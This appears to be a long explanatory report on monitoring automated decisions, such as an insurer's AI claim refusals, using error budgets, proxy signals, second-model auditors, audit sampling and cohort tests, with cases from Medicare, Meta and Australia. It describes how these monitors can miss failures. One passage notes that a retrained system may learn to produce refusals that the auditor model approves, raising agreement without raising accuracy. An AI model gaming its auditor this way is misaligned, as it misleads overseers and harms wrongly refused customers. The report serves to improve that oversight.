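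Weighting errors by severity can make such failures more visible. Suppose a wrongly refused hospital stay counts as 10 points and any other wrong refusal as 1. With errors at 2% everywhere, the total would be 2,360 points a month, which the insurer sets as its budget. If the error rate rises to 10% for hospital stays and falls to 1.7% elsewhere, the system makes 1,866 errors, which is within the old budget of 2,000. But those errors add up to 3,666 points, or 155% of the weighted budget. The weighted total fluctuates more than a simple count because it depends heavily on a few hospital cases. Choosing the weights also requires a judgement about harm. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which proposes treating an AI agent's autonomy as a privilege with a budget, describes such weights as organisational policy and not universal constants.

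### When the budget runs out

An error budget changes behaviour only if the organisation has agreed in advance what happens when it runs out. Thurgood's example policy, written for a game service at Google, applies when the service has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks. It halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

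Other guidance from Google recommends smaller steps before a freeze. In one policy that Google Cloud describes, automatic alerts go to the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day error budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features a last resort and suggests first shifting some of the developers' time to reliability work.

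Halting releases makes sense for these services because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. If the insurer's errors come from the version already in use, halting releases would do little, because that version would go on refusing claims. The insurer's policy has to restrict the refusals themselves. *Eval Gate Operations*, an internal guide at the shopping-rewards company Fetch Rewards, takes this approach. If an AI component's safety score falls below its minimum, the company automatically stops sending it traffic. The guide recommends this over reinstalling an older version because staff can easily undo it after a false alarm.

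A policy for the insurer might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Projected errors reach 75% of the monthly budget | Double the audits and stop extending automatic refusals to new kinds of claims |
| Projected errors exceed the monthly budget | Require human approval for every refusal |
| The burn rate exceeds 2.5 over both seven and two days | Require human approval immediately, whatever remains of the budget |
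| Audit verdicts are more than two weeks overdue | Treat the error rate as unknown and require human approval until they arrive |

The insurer should also avoid Thurgood's rule for ending a halt. If it pauses the class, the bad refusals drop out of the four-week window after four weeks, so the budget appears to recover even if nobody has fixed the system. A later section covers what evidence to require instead.

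### Proposals for AI decisions

Some operators of AI systems already use burn-rate alerts, but for failures they can see immediately. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a working ranking system with alerts for failed calls, unusable scores and slow responses. About 99.8% of calls produced a usable score, against a target of 99%, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the rankings were good.

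Several practitioners have proposed budgets for the quality of decisions, without reporting any results. *Your AI Agent Is Available, Fast, and Making Terrible Decisions* (Fox, 2026) suggests a target for the reversal rate, the share of all AI decisions that people override, such as a limit of 5% over 30 days for a code-review program. A decision counts only after people have had time to review it, which might take a day for code and a week for content moderation. As the budget runs low, the organisation could block new versions, review more decisions or reduce the system's autonomy.

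The reversal rate is easy to calculate but, like a count of successful appeals, it misses errors that nobody reviews. Reviewing fewer decisions would lower the rate, which could seem to justify giving the system more autonomy. Fox recognises this gap and adds a separate limit for decisions the system made with high confidence, but that limit also counts only decisions that people reversed, so it still misses unreviewed errors.

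tianpan.co's *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026) deals more directly with evidence that arrives between a day and a month late. It proposes a fast budget based on proxy signals, which the next section discusses, and a slower one based on a sample of 1% to 10% of cases that a calibrated AI model or human reviewers grade later. While the grades are missing, the dashboard shows the system's state as unknown instead of healthy. If they are too late, the organisation treats the delay itself as an incident. For the insurer, even a 1% sample would mean grading 1,000 refusals a month, compared with the 600 it audits now.

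*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) goes further by giving an agent more autonomy while its error budget is healthy and less as the budget runs down. When errors are reported late, this rule could give the insurer's system more autonomy just after errors jump, because the budget still looks healthy for the first 21 days. The framework's three studies classify 62 failures, 22 software tools and 35 deployments, but none tests whether linking autonomy to a budget reduces errors.

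The closest published experiment is the proof-of-safety test by Lamaakal and colleagues, which used delayed labels. Its results support restricting a model on late evidence, but they don't show that error budgets work, because the software used a bound on the recent error rate instead.

Medicare has set an overturn-rate limit for its recovery auditors, contractors that look for improper payments to doctors and hospitals. From May 2015, contractors had to keep their overturn rate below 10% at the first level of appeal, according to *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A contractor that exceeded the limit had to follow a corrective plan, which could restrict how many records it requested or stop some of its reviews until it had corrected the problem. Contractors also had to be at least 95% accurate, a separate requirement that doesn't depend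 on who appeals. Contract terms quoted by AAPC, an association for medical coders, require the agency to calculate overturn rates separately for each issue under review and update them every three months.

The available figures don't show whether the target worked. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that the contractors denied about 35,000 claims in 2019. Providers appealed almost 20,000 of those denials and won at least partly in 56% of the appeals. That rate is far above 10%, but the target leaves out denials for missing documents and claims that providers corrected during the appeal, so some or all of the contractors may still have met it.

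## Can faster signals stand in for the missing evidence?

The insurer waits about three weeks to learn whether a refusal was wrong. But within days it can count complaints, check whether the incoming claims have changed, and compare the system's answers with another model's. These are proxy signals, which tend to move with the error rate but don't measure it.

### What each signal observes

| What the signal observes | Example at the insurer | How it can move without more errors | How it can stay level while errors rise |
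|---|---|---|---|
| People | Complaints, calls, handlers overriding draft refusals | A news story or a price rise prompts more calls | Customers give up, or busy handlers approve everything |
| Inputs | A different mix of claims | The system handles the new claims equally well | The same claims arrive, but the right answers have changed |
| The model | Lower confidence, or more disagreement with another version | Claims look unusual, but the system still decides them correctly | The model stays confident in wrong answers, or both versions make the same mistake |
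| A second model as auditor | The share of refusals that the auditor model marks as wrong | The auditor model reads the policy too generously | The auditor model makes the same errors as the system |

Signals from people are the slowest. Solozobov puts their delay at days to weeks and notes that policy changes, seasons and staffing also affect these signals. HMRC's calls, for instance, came from ineligible claimants as well as eligible ones. But a customer who complains may know something that isn't in the claim file, so complaints can reveal errors that no check on the file would find.

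Input signals are available almost immediately. Financial firms often use the population stability index, for which the insurer would sort its claims into groups and add up this quantity over the groups:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If large claims rise from 20% to 40% of the total and small ones fall from 80% to 60%, the index is 0.139 + 0.058, or about 0.197. That is just under 0.2, which Solozobov gives as the usual threshold for a significant shift. The calculation does not take into account whether the refusals were correct.

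Two input shifts of similar size can have opposite effects on a model's error rate. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) trained an income-prediction model on Californians and tested it in other parts of the United States. Average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

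Disagreement between models should produce fewer false alarms than input drift, because two models often still agree on unfamiliar cases that are easy to decide. Solozobov makes this argument but did not test it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* adds that disagreement cannot detect degradation that affects all the models in the same way.

### Estimating errors from the model's confidence

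If a model is well calibrated, its confidence scores can be used to estimate its error rate, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. Refusals with a confidence of 0.99 should be wrong 1% of the time, and those with a confidence of 0.965 should be wrong 3.5% of the time. Suppose 60% of the insurer's refusals have the higher score and 40% the lower. The estimated error rate is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 3.5%, or 2.0%. If harder claims arrive and the proportions reverse, the estimate rises to 2.5% the same day, with no verdicts needed.

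Other versions use the scores less directly. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes one that learns a confidence threshold from old cases with known answers. If 98% of old refusals were correct, the insurer would set the threshold at the score that 98% of them exceeded. If only 96% of new refusals exceed it, the estimated error rate is 4%. Another version uses the fall in average confidence since launch to estimate the fall in accuracy, treating the two as equal.

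All of these methods fail when the error rate at a given score changes. Suppose the insurer rewrites its policies and refusals with a confidence of 0.99 are now wrong 5% of the time. The true error rate is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 3.5%, or 4.4%, but the scores haven't changed, so the estimate is still 2.0%. Solozobov notes that such estimates are typically too optimistic when an organisation most needs an accurate one.

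*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that changing conditions can degrade calibration drastically. The hospital model described earlier had begun to lose calibration within six months. The insurer can check whether its scores are still calibrated only by comparing them with verdicts, which arrive late.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Solozobov tested three kinds of signal on 590,540 online card payments made over 182 days. A simple fraud model learned from the first 30 days. Monitors then tracked the model's scores, 52 of its inputs and its uncertainty over five further 30-day windows. Solozobov altered the data in these windows and counted a change as detected if the combined monitoring score fell more than 0.05 below its level on the unaltered data.

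When Solozobov added growing amounts of noise to three inputs, the monitors detected the change in all five windows. They did so again when Solozobov also flipped 3% to 30% of the fraud labels. When Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, the monitors detected nothing in any window.

The perfect results are less impressive than they look, because the monitors detected a change that did no harm and was easy to find. In the first window with added noise, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. Solozobov reports that the measure of input drift reached 13 times the level the monitors treat as total drift.

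In a separate simulation, Solozobov estimated how much the adequacy of the evidence would decline over 30 to 180 days without new labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell to 0.42 after 60 days if nothing changed, and to 0.24 if the link between inputs and fraud changed. These figures depend on decay rates that Solozobov chose, so they illustrate the harm from waiting more than they measure it.

The failure to detect relabelled frauds was inevitable. Suppose a court rules that a common exclusion in the insurer's policies doesn't apply to physiotherapy. The next day the same kinds of claims arrive, and the system refuses the same ones with the same confidence, but many of these refusals are now wrong. An alarm calculated from the claims alone is exactly as likely to go off as before. If it went off in 10% of weeks before the ruling, it will go off in 10% of weeks afterwards, however many refusals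 are wrong.

A more sensitive test can't help, because the claims contain no difference for it to find. The same limit applies to the model's confidence and to disagreement between two fixed models, since both depend only on the claims. A reviewer or model given the ruling could find the errors. Solozobov points out that fraudsters can create this situation on purpose by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

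### Second models as auditors

A second model can review every refusal on the day the system issues it. But it exposes an error only if it disagrees with the system, so its value depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of covered claims that the system and the auditor model would each wrongly refuse, and ρ the correlation between their errors:

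share both refuse wrongly = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5% of covered claims and the auditor model would wrongly refuse 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of covered claims, so the auditor model exposes nine in ten of the system's errors. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong on 5%, so the auditor model exposes none of the system's errors, even though its own accuracy is the same.

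Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With the insurer's figures, an auditor model would miss 57% of the system's errors at the higher correlation and 44% at the lower one.

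In the tests, pairing models from different families made little difference. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted fewer false statements than two from different families. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between the models. When the tests used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

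Studies of models that grade or check text have found similar overlap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from a different model family did not make the auditor's verdicts more independent of the judge's. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with one in three by chance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with two cheaper models that return only probabilities. The language models repeated 96.0% and 86.5% of the cheaper models' most confident errors, compared with about half if their errors were independent. More expensive language models also repeated these errors.

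Adding auditors helps less than expected when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

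Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Some shared errors can be detected without any verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues asked both models about each statement and, separately, its opposite. The insurer could ask whether a claim is covered and, in a separate request, whether it is excluded. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them. If both models do this on the same 6 claims out of 100, they share at least 6 errors. But a model that answers both questions wrongly doesn't contradict itself, so this check finds only some of the shared errors.

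### Combining many guesses with a few true verdicts

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method that tried to do without verdicts. It adapted the Podkopaev and Ramdas alarm by training a second model to predict the first model's errors, then tracking the share of cases with a high predicted error. On artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years, it caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, but just 1.9% of its alarms were false.

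The guarantee against false alarms assumes that sound decisions with a high predicted error don't become more common after launch. The researchers found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but an organisation without verdicts can't check this for itself.

Prediction-powered estimation removes the need for this assumption by using a small random sample of true verdicts to correct the guesses:

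estimated error rate = mean guess + mean of (true verdict − guess) in the audited sample

Suppose an auditor model marks 2.0% of 23,000 refusals from one week as wrong. Reviewers fully check another 400 refusals from the same week and find 16 errors, or 4.0%. The model marked only 10 of those 400 as wrong, or 2.5%. The correction is therefore 1.5 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate from 2.0% to 3.5%.

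Combining the audits with the auditor model's verdicts makes the estimate more precise. The 400 audits alone would give an estimate of 4.0%, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. If the auditor model caught nine of the 16 errors and wrongly marked one sound refusal as an error, the combined estimate would have a margin of about 1.4 points. Audits alone would need about 760 files to match that. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that such methods can't cut the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judging model is no more capable than the model it judges.

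Poor guesses can make the estimate worse. If the auditor model marked 10% of refusals at random, the margin would grow to about 3.5 points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies every guess by a weight. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the true verdicts. Setting the weight from earlier data keeps the estimate correct on average even if the guesses are bad.

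Zhang and colleagues used these estimates in a confidence sequence, with one true label and 15 guesses at each step. In an image-recognition test, growing noise pushed the error rate over the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without true labels never raised an alarm. In a test of a language model answering increasingly hard questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 530.

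The combined method cut the delay by about a fifth in the image test and an eighth in the language test. The alarm came sooner when the guesses were better. In the language test, it came at about step 509 on average with the weakest guessing model and about step 450 with the strongest. By default, these tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which an insurer might find too high.

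True labels arrived immediately in these experiments. The insurer's verdicts are three weeks old, so it should combine them with the auditor model's guesses for refusals of the same age. If it adds an old correction to this week's guesses, it assumes the model's mistakes haven't changed. After the court ruling on physiotherapy, the guesses and the old correction would both stay the same while the true error rate rose. Prediction-powered estimation reduces the number of audits the insurer needs but doesn't shorten the evidence lag.

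### Why most alarms can be false

Bad weeks are rare, so even a good signal can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of weeks are bad, and a signal fires in 90% of bad weeks and 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 weeks, it would fire in 45 of the 50 bad weeks and 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, would come in bad weeks. In a typical year, the insurer would get about seven alarms, five of them false.

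Reducing false alarms would make the signal's alarms much more reliable, while catching more of the bad weeks would hardly help. If the signal fired in only 1% of good weeks, 83% of its alarms would be right, compared with 34% if it instead fired in every bad week.

The insurer could also wait for two signals to fire together. If each has the original rates and they err independently, 81% of joint alarms are correct. But a news story might increase both calls and complaints, and if two signals always move together, the second adds no information.

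A quiet week is more informative, since only 5 of the 860 weeks without an alarm are bad. But this holds only if the signal responds to the kind of failure that occurs. If every failure left the inputs unchanged, a signal based on them would fire equally often in good and bad weeks, and 5% of the quiet weeks would still be bad.

Few organisations can know these rates for the tools they use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these gave no formal evaluation, and only nine sources reported one in live production. Naveed and colleagues list better validation of proxies among six directions for future work.

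The insurer could compare its own signal with later verdicts, but this would take years. If 5% of weeks are bad, it will see about ten bad weeks in four years. Even if the signal fires in nine of those ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

### Letting a signal trigger audits

Most alarms from a proxy signal are false, so the signal is better suited to deciding when to collect evidence than whether to restrict a class. Cao's method, for example, compares the average inputs in each block of decisions with their normal values. If the averages look unusual, it requests the true label for every decision in the next block. Only these labels count towards an alarm.

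Cao's experiments allowed labels for 0.2% to 1% of decisions in normal conditions. When inputs changed and errors rose, the method raised an alarm after about 840 to 2,230 decisions on average. Even the best of three rules that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long. A rule that normally labels one decision in 500 may go hundreds of decisions without a label, while a method that monitors the inputs can start labelling as soon as they change.

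The method performed poorly when errors rose without any change in the inputs. In the hardest test, it detected none of 500 simulated failures within 200,000 decisions. A hybrid that also requested labels based on past verdicts detected 451. An organisation therefore needs some regular audits even when its proxy signals show no problem.

The method required many labels even for harmless shifts, including more than 99% of them for the move from California to Washington, where errors fell. The insurer couldn't keep up with that demand, since 840 audits would take six weeks at its usual 20 a day. It needs to set a fixed number of extra audits for each alarm.

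Suppose that when the signal fires, the insurer doubles its audits to 40 a day for five days, reviewing 200 of the latest refusals ahead of the normal queue. It treats the problem as confirmed if at least seven are wrong. The chance of finding that many is 88% if the true error rate has jumped to 5%, but 3% if it is still 1.5%. Given the signal's rates, confirmation raises the probability of a real problem from 32% to 93%. Without confirmation, the probability falls to 6%, close to where it was before the signal fired.

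If the signal fires at the end of the first bad week, the insurer has its answer on day 12, compared with day 26 in the earlier example with 100 ordinary verdicts. Wrong refusals would then exceed the tolerated number by about 1,200 instead of 2,600. This advantage disappears if the signal doesn't fire or if reviewers can't get the documents they need within five days.

The insurer could also require human approval while the audits run. If handlers caught the errors, this short hold would limit the excess to about 700. But five false alarms a year would mean about 80,000 unnecessary approvals, compared with 500 extra audits if the signal triggered only audits. A hold is easier to justify for refusals of urgent treatment than for the whole class. If the hold ends automatically unless the audits confirm a problem, the proxy signal alone can't keep the class restricted.

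### When people and models are judged by the signal

A proxy signal becomes less reliable once someone benefits from changing it. In Solozobov's example, a company uses an anomaly score as a substitute for confirmed fraud. Fraudsters can then design transactions that score low, so the company's apparent fraud rate falls while its losses continue.

Staff can have the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose handlers override 3% of the system's draft refusals and the insurer starts rewarding teams with few overrides. If handlers then approve doubtful refusals, the override rate might fall to 1% even though the system's drafts are no better. A complaints target could have a similar result if staff record some complaints as enquiries or make the complaint form harder to find.

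Models can also adapt to a signal. If the insurer retrains its system to produce decisions that the auditor model approves, the system may learn which refusals pass, including wrong ones. Agreement between the two models would then rise even if accuracy did not.

Random audits can expose this. In the earlier example, the auditor model marked 2.0% of refusals as wrong, and the audits added a correction of 1.5 points, bringing the estimated error rate to 3.5%. If retraining cuts the share marked wrong to 0.5% while the true error rate stays at 3.5%, the correction grows to 3.0 points. The insurer will notice only if it keeps auditing refusals at random and doesn't use the audit results for bonuses or training.

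## Which decisions should the restriction cover?

If audits confirm that the insurer's refusals have become less accurate, the insurer could require human approval for all 100,000 refusals a month, or only for the cohort where the errors seem to be concentrated. Requiring approval for every refusal also delays sound ones and leaves handlers less time for each case. Restricting only the cohort reduces both problems, but that choice is based on fewer audit verdicts and may miss some of the faulty decisions.

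### How an average hides a bad cohort

Suppose 90,000 of the refusals concern claims filed electronically, and 10,000 concern paper forms that software scans and reads. If 1.2% of the electronic refusals and 9% of the paper ones are wrong, then:

overall error rate = (90,000 × 1.2% + 10,000 × 9%) ÷ 100,000 = (1,080 + 900) ÷ 100,000 = 1.98%

The class is within its 2% limit, although a paper refusal is 7.5 times as likely to be wrong as an electronic one. Handlers would check about 50 refusals for each wrong one if they had to approve every refusal, but about 11 if they had to approve just the paper ones. Checking only paper refusals would cover 45% of the errors with a tenth of the work.

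The average error rate can also rise when neither cohort gets worse. If paper refusals double to 20,000 and electronic ones fall to 80,000, the average rises to 2.8%. An insurer that watched only the average might look for a change in the model when only the way customers filed their claims had changed.

Small cohorts are harder to judge. The insurer's 600 monthly audits include about 60 paper refusals. If 5 of those are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 3.6% to 18.1%, all of it above 2%. But a cohort of 1,000 refusals gets only about six audits a month. Even if its true error rate were 9%, there would be a 57% chance of finding no errors in the six audits.

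### The danger of searching for bad cohorts

The insurer may not know in advance that it should compare paper with electronic claims. It might instead divide its refusals by ten regions and four products, which gives 40 cohorts, and test each at the 5% level, so that a sound cohort has a 5% chance of failing. If all 40 are sound and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, and on average two will fail. Dividing the cohorts by three languages as well would give 120 tests and an average of six false alarms.

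Testing only the worst-looking cohort doesn't avoid this problem, because the insurer has already compared all 40 to find it. As with repeated checks, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, and so test each cohort at the 0.125% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but misses more bad cohorts.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the share of flagged cohorts that are sound, averaged over many searches. The usual method, named after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, has four steps:

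1. For each cohort, calculate a p-value, which is the chance of finding at least as many errors if its true error rate were exactly 2%.
2. Rank the cohorts from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Give each rank a threshold, equal to the rank times the permitted share of false flags, divided by the number of cohorts.
4. Find the last cohort in the ranking whose p-value is within its threshold, and flag it and every cohort ranked before it.

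With 40 cohorts and a permitted share of 10%, the top of the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0100 | No |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 | No |

If all the other p-values are above 0.10, the method flags three cohorts. Testing each cohort at the 5% level would flag all five in the table, and dividing the 5% by 40 would flag only the first. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, but not for every kind of overlap between cohorts. It covers only one search, so an insurer that repeats the search every month will accumulate false alarms.

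A permitted share of 10% may be reasonable if flagged refusals only need a handler's approval, since the insurer can easily lift that requirement. It is harder to justify if a flag leaves customers without an answer.

### Partial pooling and regression to the mean

Suppose the overall error rate has risen to 3%, and the insurer audits 20 refusals in each of the 40 cohorts to find out where the errors are. In one cohort, 3 of the 20 are wrong, or 15%. This could be due to chance, because if every cohort had a true error rate of 3%, there would be a 57% probability of finding three or more errors in at least one cohort's sample.

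Partial pooling combines a cohort's own results with what is known about the others. The insurer starts with a prior, an estimate it would make before seeing the cohort's audits, and decides how many audits that estimate is worth:

pooled error rate = (errors found + prior rate × prior weight) ÷ (audits + prior weight)

With a prior of 3% worth 100 cases, the estimate for this cohort is (3 + 3) ÷ (20 + 100), or 5%. If the insurer had instead found 30 errors in 200 audits, the same 15% error rate, the estimate would be 33 ÷ 300, or 11%, because the prior matters less when a cohort has more audits.

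The prior's weight should reflect how much true error rates differ between cohorts. A weight of 100 suits a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points around the 3% average. If the standard deviation is about 3.7 points, the weight should be only 20, and the estimate for the same cohort rises to 9%. The insurer can estimate this spread from past audits, but those audits may be a poor guide when a new fault affects only one cohort. Pooling would then make the insurer slower to recognise the fault.

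The worst of 40 cohorts has usually had some bad luck as well as a higher error rate, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat (regression to the mean). If the pooled estimate of 5% is right, another 20 audits of the cohort will find one error on average, so its observed error rate will typically fall from 15% to about 5% even if the insurer does nothing. If the insurer retrained the system in the meantime, the insurer could easily credit the retraining with the improvement.

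The insurer can avoid this mistake by using one set of audits to find suspicious cohorts and a new set to judge them. A hundred new audits would take five days at the usual pace. They would find about 15 errors if the true error rate were 15%, but about three if it were 3%. To judge a repair, the insurer should also leave out the audits that made the cohort look bad.

### Where to draw the boundary

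Audits can show where errors are concentrated without showing why. Suppose most of the wrong refusals found so far concern physiotherapy claims on paper forms, and the cause is scanning software that misreads dates. If the insurer restricts only physiotherapy claims, misread dates will keep causing wrong refusals of other paper claims. The restriction should cover all decisions affected by the same cause, which here means all refusals that rely on scanned dates. The insurer can test this explanation by auditing some paper claims for other treatments before it sets the restriction.

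If the insurer doesn't yet know the cause, it can look for a rule, model version or data source that the wrong refusals have in common. To do this, it needs a record of what each refusal relied on. The region where errors appeared is often a weaker guide. HMRC's travel data failed most visibly in Northern Ireland, but most of the wrongly suspended claimants lived elsewhere.

Weaker evidence can justify restricting a cohort when errors in it could cause severe harm. The insurer might require approval for refusals of urgent treatment after a few errors, but wait for more audits before doing the same for refusals of dental check-ups. In Utah's prescribing pilots, described in a later section, the boundaries are set by class of medicine.

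The insurer must also define the restriction using information it has before it refuses a claim. It can't restrict "refusals that customers would overturn on appeal", because it doesn't yet know which those are. Relying on categories that the system assigns is also risky, because the system may assign them wrongly. If it labels 15% of the 2,000 hospital claims refused each month as outpatient claims, a restriction on hospital claims will miss 300 refusals a month. After starting a restriction, the insurer should therefore check a sample of the refusals that still go out automatically.

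### Meta's Colombian police cartoon

For automated content removals, the restriction should sometimes cover only a single image. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that altered the national police crest to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's handling of individual posts, gives the fullest account in its decision *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

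Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. It converts each image into a string of data called a hash, which software can use to automatically remove matching images, including ones people posted long before. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that bank. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which covers inciting violence.

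Other users had posted the same image, and 210 of the 215 who appealed (98%) won. Meta had a system for detecting stored images with many successful appeals, and it alerted the company's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post. When the Oversight Board took up the case a month later, still nobody had reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for reviewing it. Meta then restored the post and reversed all the other removals, along with the penalties on users' accounts.

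The usual bias in overturn rates mattered less here because the images were identical. A correct verdict on one copy applied to all of them unless the surrounding text changed the meaning. Meta could have paused removals of this image after a few successful appeals and kept using the rest of the bank.

An error rate for the whole bank could easily have hidden the problem. If a bank caused 100,000 removals a month and one wrong image accounted for 500 of them, that image would add only half a percentage point to that rate. The real number of removals is not public, because Meta barred the Oversight Board from disclosing it. Meta checked the accuracy of individual banks but had no accuracy figures for individual content policies.

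The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess stored images with high rates of appeal and success, limit how long this takes, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes the company's response. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a cluster of matching content once a small number of appeals have succeeded, provided the success rate is high enough. Reviewers then check the content again. For some established content banks, staff pulled content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for possible review.

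Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker but did not commit to one time limit for all banks. It declined to publish error rates by policy, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could mislead. The precision figures it began publishing in 2025 are platform-wide, so they don't show error rates by policy. Meta's response includes no results for the circuit breaker.

### Australia's jobseeker penalties

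Australia's employment department used legal provisions to define which decisions its restriction covered. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to can have their payments suspended, reduced or finally cancelled. People whose payments are cancelled lose four weeks of income and must apply again.

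Until April 2022, the law required a person's payment to be cancelled if they were in the last stage of the process and failed again without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so a decision-maker also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the agencies changed neither the software nor their procedures. The computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse.

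The Ombudsman found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion that the law required, though a lawful decision-maker might still have cancelled some of the payments. Auditing more cases would not have exposed this fault while the auditors shared the agencies' assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but it made the same assumption.

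The process also produced ordinary errors. The government hires companies to help people find work. These companies report missed tasks, and Services Australia investigates the reports at the last stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that, after speaking to the people concerned, the agency rejected 27% of the 18,170 reports it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. These mistakes came before the cancellation decision, so pausing cancellations would not correct them.

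External lawyers raised the legal problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause these cancellations until 4 July. If cancellations came at a steady pace, about 350 happened between the warning and the pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the right response in September was unclear, but concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice.

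The department then extended the restriction one kind of decision at a time, on dates listed by DEWR:

| Pause began | Kind of decision | Status after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancelling payments for persistent failures | Paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancelling payments when people don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks | Resumed |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancelling payments and imposing waiting periods when people lose work through their own behaviour | Paused |
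| 6 March 2025 | Reducing payments for persistent failures | Paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Suspending payments for refusing suitable work | Resumed |
| 5 July 2025 | Cancelling payments for refusing suitable work | Paused |

The first pause was too narrow. The 2022 amendment had changed the rules for both reducing and cancelling payments, but reductions for persistent failures continued for another eight months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that after the first pause, 45 more people had their payments wrongly cancelled by automation under the reconnection rule. Pausing every type of decision affected by the amendment would have stopped the reductions from the start, and checking the cancellations that still went out could have found the 45 wrongful ones.

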